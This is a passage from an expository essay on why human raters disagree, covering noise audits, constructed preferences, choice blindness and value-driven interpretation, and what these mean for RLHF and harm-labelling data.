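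The different conclusions suggest that the method doesn't simply find value conflict wherever a topic is controversial. But the "spread" that Alvarez and Brehm estimated is how far people's answers departed from what the model predicted from their beliefs, not how much each person's answers varied over time. A belief missing from the model would also produce such departures.

The method also has the problem that Ana and Ben illustrated earlier. If poorly informed people's answers are harder to predict, an analyst who attributes this to uncertainty has to assume that these people's beliefs affect their answers as strongly as well-informed people's beliefs affect theirs.

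In Zaller and Feldman's model, people who call more considerations to mind give less variable answers, even when their values conflict. In the example above, drawing three considerations instead of one raised the chance of two matching answers from 68% to 81%, although the underlying conflict was the same. If informed people call more considerations to mind, a narrower spread among them would therefore not show that the others were merely uncertain. This objection applies less to the abortion result than to the result on racial policy, because it concerns cases in which information appears to narrow the spread.

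The test also compares people who already differ in how much they know. People better informed about abortion may have sought out information because they held a firm view. Giving information to randomly chosen people would avoid this problem, but the information might also change their preferences.

### Judges who sentence the same cases

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, use the word "noise" much more broadly, to mean unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be identical, whatever is going on in the person's mind. Their examples include two judges in the same courthouse who give different sentences for the same crime, and a single judge who decides differently on Monday and Wednesday.

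Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend that organisations measure noise with a noise audit, in which several people in the same job judge the same cases. One of their main examples is a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges chose sentences for 16 cases. The case descriptions gave only relevant facts, such as whether the crime was robbery or fraud and whether the defendant had offended before, according to a passage of theirs quoted in Simple Justice's *The Sound of Uniqueness* (2021). Kahneman told UBS, the Swiss bank, that sentences for the same case could range from 15 days to 15 years.

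The authors divide the total variation, which they call system noise, into parts. Level noise is the variation in how severe judges are on average. Pattern noise is the variation that remains, which arises because a judge may be harsh on one kind of case and lenient on another. Some of that pattern is stable, and the rest comes and goes with the occasion. In *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'* (2021), they mention mood, fatigue and the weather as circumstances with small but detectable effects on judges. The squares of the components add up:

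$$\text{System noise}^2 = \text{Level noise}^2 + \text{Pattern noise}^2$$

$$\text{Pattern noise}^2 = \text{Stable pattern noise}^2 + \text{Occasion noise}^2$$

In an invented audit, two judges each sentence the same robbery and the same fraud twice, with no memory of the first occasion. The sentences are in years.

| | Robbery, first time | Robbery, second time | Fraud, first time | Fraud, second time | Judge's average |
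|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Adams | 11 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Judge Brown | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The average sentence is 7 years for the robbery and 5 for the fraud. The four sentences for the robbery differ from their average by 4, 2, −4 and −2 years, so the mean squared difference is 10. For the fraud, it is 2. The average of these two values, 6, is the squared system noise.

The overall average is 6 years, and each judge's average is 2 years from it, so squared level noise is $2^2 = 4$. Given the average for each case and his general severity, we would expect Adams to give 9 years for the robbery and 7 for the fraud. His actual averages are 10 and 6, a difference of one year in each case. Brown's averages also differ by one year from what we would expect, in the opposite directions, so squared stable pattern noise is 1. Every sentence is one year from that judge's average for the case,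 so squared occasion noise is also 1. The components add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

An auditor who asked for each sentence only once could still separate level noise from pattern noise, but couldn't divide pattern noise into its stable and occasional parts. Even a full audit wouldn't identify a particular sentence as noise, because noise is a statistical property of a set of judgements, as Kahneman stresses in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*. A developer could therefore learn from an audit how noisy a set of ratings is, but not which ratings to delete.

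### Is a strict judge noisy?

Two-thirds of the squared noise in the table comes from Adams being consistently more severe than Brown. Adams may have thought hard about punishment and would defend every year he adds. His severity still counts as noise in this analysis because the judges are supposed to be interchangeable. Sunstein told UChicago News that people should not benefit or suffer from the luck of which decision-maker they get. This argument applies even if both judges' views are defensible, since a robber has reason to complain if the choice of courtroom adds six years to the sentence.

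Simple Justice, a blog about criminal law, objects to the word "noise" because it is too common and too easily confused with other problems. The blogger adds that he would never have expected judges to agree closely, and he calls sentencing "voodoo". A defender of judicial discretion could go further and argue that a legislature that sets a wide range of permitted sentences has asked judges to use their own sense of justice. Kahneman and colleagues see that discretion as a source of the problem. According to USApp's *Book Review*, one remedy is to assign several judges to a case. If four judges drawn independently averaged their sentences, squared system noise in the example would fall from 6 to 1.5, and both Adams's general severity and his bad days would have less effect on the sentence.

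Much of the research on rater disagreement tries to preserve this kind of stable difference. Suppose Adams and Brown are raters who score two chatbot replies for harm, and the numbers in the table are their scores. Gordon and colleagues would try to remove only the variation between a rater's own answers, which has a squared value of 1, and would keep the other 5 as disagreement between people. Plank's definition of human label variation would also include a stable difference in outlook, provided it wasn't an error. An auditor following Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein would report squared noise of 6 from the same scores.

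Whether Adams's severity is noise depends on what the ratings are for, as with the "dehumanizing" posts that Resnick and colleagues discuss. It is noise if the company hired him to apply a written policy, but part of the answer if the company wants to know what a varied public finds harmful.

Level noise can also combine several causes. A rater may give high harm scores because she cares more about safety than other raters do, or because she reads 8 on the scale as "somewhat harmful" while they read it as "very harmful". The first is a difference in values and the second a difference in interpretation, but both raise her average.

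Developers train reward models on raters' comparisons of two replies. These comparisons remove level noise, because a rater who adds three points to every score still ranks the replies in the same order. But they don't remove stable pattern noise. If the robbery and the fraud in the table were two replies, Adams would consistently rate the robbery as more harmful, while Brown would on average see no difference between them.

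## Experiments on preferences formed while rating

Zaller and Feldman explained unstable survey answers by the considerations that happen to come to mind. Psychologists who study choice have gone further and argued that people often have no preference until someone asks for one, and then construct it from whatever the question makes prominent, such as a price, a probability or a number they have just heard. This idea is usually called the construction of preference, after the title of a 1995 article by Paul Slovic.

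### Choosing, pricing and matching

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both bets paid just under $4 on average.

Participants chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Many chose the safer bet but asked for more money for the riskier one. Of 173 participants, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal was rare, although careless answers would probably have produced reversals in both directions. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust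 too little for the odds, whereas people who choose give the odds more weight.

Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, found a similar effect on trade-off weights. They described two road safety programmes, one that would cut annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million and another that would cut them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. About two-thirds of the people asked to choose between them picked the one that would save more lives. Other participants saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Only about 4% of them gave a number that implied they preferred the programme that would save more lives.

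The expensive programme saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. Anyone who chooses it values a life at that much or more. But someone who says the programmes would be equal if the expensive one cost $40 million values those 70 lives at $28 million, or $400,000 each. Tversky and colleagues concluded that people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they match.

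The same could happen with the pet replies, where the list scored 8 for helpfulness and 3 for safety and the rejection scored 5 and 7. If a rater picks the rejection, her weight on helpfulness must be below 0.571. But if we instead ask how helpful the list would have to be to match the rejection and she says 7.5, her answer implies a weight of about 0.615, so she should have picked the list. Both answers are possible for the rater with a vague weight between 0.50 and 0.65. The format of the question may determine which part of a vague range a person uses.

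### Arbitrary numbers and orderly choices

In *"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with about $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

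The students' answers still looked sensible when compared with one another. Almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one. An analyst who checked each student's answers for consistency would have found orderly preferences and no sign that the arbitrary number had affected them.

The strength of such anchors is uncertain. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated a related experiment by Ariely and colleagues, in which people named their price for listening to unpleasant sounds, and found a much weaker effect. Pairwise comparisons also cancel out an anchor that raises all of a rater's scores equally, but they don't protect against the road safety result, because a change in trade-off weights can reverse the ranking.

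### Why construction fits none of the three categories

A constructed preference differs from noise in that the format of the question pushes most people in the same direction. If a developer asked a thousand people to match the road safety programmes, the average would be precise but would still contradict the average from a thousand people asked to choose between them.

It need not involve ambiguity either. The bets came with exact odds and payoffs, and nothing suggests that people misread them when they set a price, so a developer probably couldn't fix a case like this by clarifying the item.

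Value conflict also seems the wrong category when one person gives both answers. She values both lives and money, but this doesn't tell us how much of one she would give up for the other. If that weight came from how the question was asked, she had no standing value for another person to disagree with. Two groups of raters could appear to have different values only because one group chose between replies and the other scored them separately.

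A constructed preference can still be informative. The students did prefer keyboards to trackballs, and nobody in the road safety study wanted more deaths at a higher cost. These experiments are better evidence that people construct weights and prices than that they construct all their likes and dislikes.

### Four kinds of rating

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to feedback on AI systems. They argue that developers should ask whether ratings are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four types and use them to classify 44 cases in which one person gave the same reply very different scores.

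| Type | What lies behind the rating | Suggested treatment | Cases (of 44) | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | Exclude or give less weight | 25 (57%) | 36.5 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed from whatever is prominent at the time | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 (32%) | 33.1 |
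| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task, or inattention | Fix the task or screen raters | 4 (9%) | 31.0 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may not be fully formed | Use for training | 1 (2%) | 22.0 |

Under the definitions used here, non-attitudes and slips of attention are noise, and a clash of genuine preferences is value conflict. Ghafouri and colleagues separately discuss ambiguity, where one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. They accept that consistency checks won't reveal this difference.

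The 44 cases come from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with AI models. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), 1,500 participants across 75 countries rated replies on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had scored identical replies, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart.

One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classed this as a non-attitude. Another rater gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed this as a constructed preference, because a person could see the answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. A third rater gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt. This was a measurement artifact, since the 47 suggests that the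 rater hadn't read the reply.

The percentages describe only these inconsistent cases, so they don't imply that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. Some of the repeated ratings may also not come from separate occasions. According to *PRISM-X*, participants rated two replies from the same model at each turn of a conversation after the first. A model can produce the same short greeting twice. A rater who saw two identical replies together and thought she had to pick a winner might have scored them differently for that reason alone.

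Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar prompts they rated. This figure appears to include different replies to the same prompt, and a rater who scores a good reply well above a bad one is doing the task properly. Ghafouri and colleagues found 135 large gaps between ratings of identical prompts, but only 65 of these involved identical replies.

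### Does content predict the class?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that a conversation's content strongly predicted its class. They put 25 of the 26 cases with generic or factual content in the non-attitude class, but none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They take this as evidence that the classes capture a real distinction.

Part of this result follows from how they classified the cases. They coded each case on five dimensions, including its content and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. Their typical profile of a non-attitude included generic or factual content, while their profile of a constructed preference included subjective, value-laden or task-based content. They say that content informed the decision without dictating it, but some association between content and category was bound to appear.

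The average score gap was 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences, so the two classes are hard to tell apart from the scores alone. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference may produce identical behaviour.

Their treatment of one factual question also shows how much the classification depends on the coder. An accurate answer about burying a geocache received scores of 89 and 15, which they classed as a non-attitude because they thought nothing about the answer's quality could explain the gap. But their coding guide uses facts about geocaching as an example of a topic on which a person could mildly prefer more or less detail.

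The distinction matters because they recommend excluding non-attitudes but keeping some constructed preferences. A developer who separated the two by content would discard unstable ratings of greetings and keep equally unstable ratings of political answers, regardless of what the raters were thinking. A better test would keep the content the same and change something else, such as whether fairness is mentioned beforehand. If mentioning it moved most raters' scores in the same direction, those raters would probably be constructing preferences. Converse expected people who merely guess to keep guessing, so their scores should not shift together.

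### Different wording for the same request

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for effects of wording in the PluriHarms dataset (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). A hundred people each rated 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs with similar meanings and found seven. They judged that three of these made the same request in different words.

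On those three pairs, 16.7% of the ratings they compared were more than 30 points apart. In the most extreme case, one rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Ghafouri and colleagues treat large differences like these as a sign of constructed preferences.

If the wording had a systematic effect, it should have changed the average score. The two reactor prompts did have different averages, 79.6 and 64.7. The two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app averaged 48.2 and 49.3, although 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Those differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, which looks more like noise. Both versions of a harmless question about the education of Goldman Sachs executives averaged 6.2.

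Even the reactor result has another explanation. One version is a question about how to "rapidly increase reactivity" while ignoring alarms, and the other is a request for a plan to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdown. A rater who knows little about reactors might read the second as a question about efficiency, which would be ambiguity. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and that one could argue any difference in wording is meaningful.

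### A noise filter that removes lenient raters

The most striking claim in the paper is that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency without repeats or matched pairs. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme:

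$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of a rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of that rater's scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores for one theme are no more alike than scores picked at random from all her ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful".

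Li and colleagues' detailed results show a smaller effect than their headline figure. Compared with using all raters, the majority verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they used only the more consistent half, and on 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The headline figure may come from adding the two, which gives 28 prompts (18.7%). They also deliberately included many borderline prompts, on which a small shift in scores can change the majority.

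The less consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points lower on average, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency ratio and average harm score was −0.65. A developer who used this filter to remove noise would therefore make the dataset stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't symmetric noise, since it is associated with more permissive judgements. But the lenient raters may not have been inconsistent.

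Prompts on the same theme can deserve very different scores. Li and colleagues chose prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater might give 10 to a question about preventing self-harm and 95 to a request for self-harm methods. A rater who gave both prompts 90 would have a lower ratio and count as more consistent, even though she missed an important difference.

Raters near the top of the scale may also have less room to vary. The ratio partly allows for this, because it compares each rater with her own scores. If a rater compressed all her scores into half the range, the variances in the numerator and denominator would shrink by the same proportion. But scoring near the top of the scale limits variation more for some themes than for others.

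Suppose two raters each score ten prompts, five about cruelty to animals and five harmless ones, which both raters score 0. The lenient rater gives the cruelty prompts 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The strict rater would add 40 to each but can't go above 100, so he gives 70, 80, 90, 100 and 100. Using the variance of all ten scores as the random baseline, we get

$$\text{lenient: } \frac{200}{725} \approx 0.28 \qquad\qquad \text{strict: } \frac{136}{2004} \approx 0.07$$

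The strict rater looks about four times as consistent, although neither rater has contradicted himself. The limit at 100 explains only a small part of the difference, since the strict rater's ratio would still have been 0.09 if the scale had continued to 110. Most of the difference arises because his high scores for cruelty are further from his zeros, which raises the baseline. Strictness alone can therefore produce a low ratio.

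This example doesn't prove that the same thing happened in PluriHarms, where some inconsistent raters may have been careless. Asking the raters to score the same prompts again would test this directly. If the strict and lenient raters contradicted themselves equally often, the filter would be selecting for severity.

A developer might not notice the change in values by checking the traits of the raters who remained after filtering. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio. The remaining raters could therefore have much the same mix of ages, incomes and political views as the original group but give higher harm scores.

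### Secretly swapped choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when someone changes their answers. He adapted a method from research on "choice blindness". In that research, experimenters asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most people didn't notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

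Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each to compare 20 pairs of AI replies. After some of the choices, Wu showed them a single reply on a new page, told them they had selected it, and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, it was the reply they had rejected. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 reported none of their four.

One participant compared explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose a reply that mentioned the planet Venus. The next page instead showed a reply claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

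Wu used AI models, with manual checks, to classify the justifications. In 21% of the swapped cases, the justification drew on the reply on the page, as in the Lucifer example. In 34.5%, it drew on the reply the participant had originally chosen, and in another 35.5% it was too vague to match to either. The remaining 9% were the detected swaps. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the reply was the wrong one, so someone who noticed but didn't say so would count as having missed it.

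Wu's experiment is good evidence that developers shouldn't treat a rater's written justification as a record of why she chose a reply. She can defend either reply afterwards, and a reader may not be able to tell which one she picked. This is a problem for any method that uses raters' explanations to classify their disagreements.

The experiment provides much weaker evidence about the original choices. Participants had already voted when Wu swapped the replies, and he didn't ask them to choose again. They may have had good reasons that they forgot within a minute, or trusted the page more than their memory. A third of the justifications matched the original choice, which suggests that many participants still remembered what they had liked about it.

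In ordinary data collection, nobody replaces a rater's vote with the opposite one, so the 91% is not an estimate of how many preference labels are wrong. Wu argues that choice blindness can also change preferences, and cites earlier studies in which people's later choices of faces and their voting intentions moved towards the swapped answer. A researcher could test whether this happens with AI replies by asking raters to compare the same pairs a week later and checking whether they changed their minds more often on the swapped pairs.

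Wu also tested how label errors affect a reward model by flipping labels at random. Flipping about 16% of them halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies in a small model, and flipping about 33% did so in a larger one. Accuracy fell much less. In the small model, flipping 20% of the labels lowered it by only 2.5 percentage points. A developer who monitored only accuracy could therefore miss the damage. However, Wu chose these error rates and didn't measure them in raters.

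### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed how people made their choices. Participants watched pairs of short clips of a delivery vehicle moving around a grid and said which path they preferred. Each move subtracted a point, each coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50. The researchers taught all participants these values beforehand.

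People who know the points can still compare clips in different ways. They might add up the points the vehicle earns in the clip, a rule called partial return, or judge how far the vehicle's moves fall short of the best possible ones, a rule called regret.

For example, suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from its destination. In clip A it makes three moves away from the destination and collects three coins, for a total of 0 points. In clip B it makes three moves towards the destination and collects nothing, for a total of −3. A is therefore better by 3 points in partial return. After A the vehicle is thirteen moves away, so it can finish the whole journey with at most 37 points, assuming no other coins. After B it is seven moves away and can finish with 40, so B is better by 3 points in regret. With these gaps, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 95% chance that a person chooses A if they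 judge by partial return, and the same chance that they choose B if they judge by regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people's choices towards a rule the researchers had selected. When they displayed each clip's partial return or regret, people's choices moved significantly towards the displayed measure. Training people to calculate one of the measures also moved their choices towards it. In a different game, participants trained in partial return still followed it more closely than an untrained group did, but training in regret had no detectable effect.

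Changing only the question had smaller effects. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes moved choices significantly towards partial return. The question about decision-making moved them slightly towards regret, but this shift could have been due to chance. In a version of the game with random events, a question intended to promote a third rule moved people significantly towards regret instead. Each training or question group had only nine or ten people.

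The researchers changed how people turned their values into a choice. The results don't show that the values themselves changed, since the researchers had fixed the points in advance and tried to leave people's values alone. The new questions also had different meanings, so someone who prefers the path with better decisions, but picks the other when asked about immediate outcomes, has answered both questions correctly. Under the definitions used here, "prefer" was ambiguous and the new wording made it clearer.

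The researchers present their methods as a way to improve training, because a reward model learns more accurately when raters choose in the way that the model assumes. This works if the developer already knows that the rule raters are taught will recover what people value. In one condition, people learned to follow partial return, but the reward functions estimated from their choices were comparatively poor. Teaching raters to follow a model also makes it harder to check the model, because a good fit to their choices is then little evidence of how they would have chosen on their own.

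### Discovered and inherent preferences

Some researchers accept the experiments on constructed preferences but doubt that people lack preferences of their own. The economists Charles Plott and David Grether set out to discredit the finding that people reverse their preferences between bets, but the reversals persisted when they repeated the experiment with real payments in 1979. In 1996 Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which is that people have consistent preferences but may need practice, feedback and incentives to find out what they are. On this view, people's first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive, and improve as they learn.

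Some evidence supports him. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) made trades with people who reversed their preferences, so that each reversal cost those people money. The reversals largely stopped after a few rounds. But the participants may have formed a consistent preference to stop the losses, rather than discovered one they already had.

Other experiments suggest that practice can shape preferences. When Ariely and colleagues had groups of people bid in repeated auctions over listening to unpleasant sounds, bids within a group became more similar, but the effect of the initial anchor remained. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003) found in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* that people's bids tended to move towards the prices from earlier rounds. Those prices shouldn't have affected bids if the market only helped people discover what a good was worth to them.

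Plott's hypothesis is also harder to apply to raters than to traders. A trader who buys something she doesn't want bears the cost, but a rater doesn't have to use the reply she picks. The feedback she gets is usually about whether she followed the guidelines or agreed with other raters, so with practice she may discover the company's preferences more reliably than her own.

Itamar Simonson (2008), in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?*, defended a different kind of standing preference. He accepted that context affects many choices but argued that some preferences are inherent and can lie dormant until a person encounters the right object. Someone may be disposed to love a product that nobody has invented yet. If asked about it in advance, she would give an unreliable answer, but her reaction when she tried it would reflect a disposition she already had.

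The kidney experiments by Boerstler and colleagues partly fit this view. People wavered on pairs that required a trade-off. They almost never wavered on the uncontroversial pairs, which would be surprising if they constructed every preference from scratch. People may have standing views about what counts in a patient's favour, and construct the exact weights only when a question requires them.

Researchers could help to decide between Plott's view and construction by giving two groups of raters different kinds of practice. One group would choose between replies, and the second would adjust one reply until it matched another. Neither group would be told what anyone else had answered. Both would then judge new pairs in the same format. If the groups started with different trade-off weights and ended with the same ones, this would support Plott's explanation, especially if those weights also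 predicted which chatbot people later paid to use. If the groups still differed after long practice, it would be more likely that the practice had formed the weights.

To test Simonson's view, researchers should measure people's attitudes before showing them an unfamiliar kind of reply. A rater who volunteers at an animal shelter may never have thought about how a chatbot should answer a question on disciplining pets. If her past treatment of animals predicts her choice however the researchers word the question, she probably had an inherent preference. If her choice depends mainly on whether the previous question was about cruelty or censorship, she probably constructed her preference while rating.

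## Studies of how values shape interpretation

A rater's values can influence what she takes an item to mean, and so affect her label before she weighs anything. The animal-shelter volunteer in the earlier example cares so much about animals that "physically discipline" makes her think of hitting, and she picks the rejection. A second rater, who cares most about giving owners practical help, takes the phrase to mean any correction by touch and picks the list.

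Suppose nothing else separates these two raters. They then disagree only if the wording is unclear and their values differ:

| | Same values | Different values |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | Agree | Disagree |
| Clear wording | Agree | Agree |

Clear wording would have prevented the disagreement, and so would shared values. By that test, all of the disagreement came from ambiguity and all of it also came from values. An analyst could assign half to each cause, but nothing about the raters makes that division more correct than another, just as there is no correct way to divide a rectangle's area between its width and its height.

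Under the definitions used here, the disagreement counts as ambiguity because it would disappear if both raters understood the prompt the same way. But this classification leaves out that the same two raters will probably split the same way on the next unclear prompt about animals, which a developer would want to know. If they had picked their readings by chance, their disagreements would tend to cancel out over many prompts.

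### One video of a protest, two stated causes

The best-known evidence that values affect interpretation comes from *They Saw a Protest* (2012), an experiment in which Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues asked people to act as jurors in a lawsuit. Protesters were suing the police for breaking up their demonstration. The police claimed that the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked their way into a building, while the protesters claimed that they had only been arguing passionately. Both sides agreed that a video was the key evidence.

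All participants watched the same video. The researchers told half of them that the protesters were opposing abortion outside an abortion clinic, and the other half that they were outside a recruitment centre, opposing the US military's ban on openly gay and lesbian people. Kahan explains in the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"* that the team cut the video from footage of a real confrontation between the anti-gay Westboro Baptist Church and a crowd of counter-demonstrators. A test on judges and lawyers confirmed that viewers would believe either story.

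The researchers also measured each participant's worldview on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. The table gives the share of each group who said the protesters had blocked pedestrians.

| Worldview | Told the protest was against abortion | Told the protest was against the military's ban |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarian | 39% | 74% |
| Egalitarian individualist | 76% | 45% |
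| Hierarchical individualist | 62% | 83% |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 56% | 35% |

Answers about whether the protesters had screamed in people's faces followed a similar pattern. The first two groups swapped places when the cause changed, so a difference in strictness can't explain their disagreement. If hierarchical communitarians simply needed more evidence before they called something blocking, they would have reported less of it in both conditions. The two groups' average rates across both conditions are almost the same, at about 57% and 61%. An analyst with only those averages would conclude that worldview hardly affected the answers.

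Kahan and colleagues attribute the pattern to motivated cognition, people's tendency to form perceptions that suit their values. They modelled the experiment on a 1950s study in which students from two colleges judged the penalties in a football game between their teams. According to Kahan, students at both colleges were much more likely to see mistakes in the penalties against their own team.

It is less clear that the jurors literally saw different things. A participant who watched pedestrians squeeze past the protesters may have seen what everyone else saw but used a narrower definition of "blocking." She may also have relied on her beliefs about how such protests usually go. Someone who has heard that anti-abortion activists often obstruct clinic doors has a reason, apart from her values, to interpret a crowded doorway as an obstruction.

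Or she may have thought that the protesters were blocking the way but denied it to support their cause. People sometimes do this. In 2017 the political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which showed more people. About one in seven Trump voters, and hardly anyone else, picked the visibly emptier picture.

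In the later study *How political partisanship can shape memories and perceptions of identical protest events*, Hennessey, Feinberg and Wilson (2021) showed all participants the same 87 seconds of footage from a Women's March. Trump supporters recalled more negative events than other participants did, such as protesters breaking windows or burning things, and many of these events had not happened. This makes a dispute about the word "blocking" a less likely explanation, because a looser definition of the word can't explain a memory of a broken window. However, the study is weaker evidence than Kahan's that values were responsible, because the researchers showed only one protest, with its real cause. Participants who couldn't remember a detail may have filled it in with what they expected of protesters.

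People with different values still often agree. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled for a police officer who had rammed a speeding driver's car, and the majority wrote that it was happy to let the video of the chase speak for itself. Researchers later surveyed 1,350 Americans about the video. According to Scientific American's *Video evidence and eyewitness accounts*, most respondents agreed with the court, although opinions differed sharply by race, income and views on social hierarchy.

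### When the facts stay the same and the standard moves

In *Double Standards in Judging Collective Action*, Reimer, Branković and colleagues (2025) used descriptions instead of video. They asked people whether each of 25 controversial protest actions, such as blocking a road, was an acceptable means of protest. Participants had no footage to misperceive, so a change in their answers would have to come from how they applied "acceptable" or what they imagined when they read each description.

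In three preregistered experiments with 2,776 people, progressive participants accepted more protest actions when they favoured the cause. For example, they were more accepting of protests for defunding the police than of protests against it. Conservatives showed a similar but weaker pattern for protests about abortion, but when the issue was defunding the police, they found the actions equally unacceptable whichever side was protesting. The shift in standards is therefore less symmetrical than the results of *They Saw a Protest* might suggest.

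Reimer and colleagues also tested whether people favour protesters of their own class, race or gender, and found no consistent evidence that they do. Participants instead favoured protesters whose cause they agreed with. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring raters' values from their demographics.

### Beliefs and toxicity labels

Researchers have looked for similar effects among people who label online comments. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), an influential early paper by Maarten Sap and colleagues, reports two online studies that compared raters' beliefs with their toxicity labels. Raters who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic but more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. As in the protest experiment, which group was stricter depended on what they were judging.

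Many datasets now include the information needed for such comparisons. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, lists several that record raters' politics or religion, and some that include questionnaires about their moral values. The newer studies suggest that no trait has a fixed effect on labels. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares raters who belong to the group that a comment is about with raters who don't. Outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than members to content about Asian people, but higher ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. The paper describes the outsiders as underestimating harm in the first case and overestimating it in the others, which assumes that the members' ratings are correct.

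Political views can relate differently to harm ratings when raters judge requests to a chatbot. Li and colleagues found that liberal, male and more educated raters tended to give the PluriHarms prompts lower harm scores, while people who had seen more toxic content online tended to give higher ones. Political differences in scores were larger among raters with more experience of online toxicity.

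Effects that depend on a combination of traits are easy to miss. *Who and What?* (2026) analyses two datasets of offensive language and reports that no rater trait had a reliable effect on its own in either. In one of them, 11 of the 15 effects retained in the analysis were features of the text, such as ethnic slurs. But age and ideology had a strong joint effect. Older conservatives rated comments as less offensive than younger conservatives did, while older liberals rated them as more offensive than younger liberals did. In an analysis of age alone, these differences would partly cancel out.

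*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) comes closest to testing whether groups respond to different things in a text. It covers 44,813 ratings of comments about people of colour. White raters gave slightly higher hate-speech scores on average, and the content that predicted a high score also differed by the rater's race. Raters of colour were more sensitive to material that depended on context, including Spanish-language comments about conflicts within a community. This difference may partly reflect values, but it may also reflect knowledge of Spanish.

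### What a correlation can't show

Suppose 70% of shelter volunteers pick the rejection over the list, compared with 50% of other raters. Perhaps 70% of volunteers and 50% of others read "physically discipline" as hitting, and everyone who reads it that way picks the rejection while everyone else picks the list. Or perhaps all raters read it as a light smack, and 70% of volunteers and 50% of others object to smacking. The correlation between volunteering and the label is the same in both cases.

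The correlation also can't show that values affected the ratings. Volunteers may rate differently because they know more about how dogs respond to punishment, or because they have seen more injured animals. Similarly, a rater in Sap and colleagues' study who scores high on the scale of racist beliefs might understand a post in African American English and object to it, or might misunderstand a phrase that speakers of the dialect consider friendly. Her beliefs might cause either reaction. For instance, she might misunderstand the phrase because her beliefs have kept her away from people who speak the dialect.

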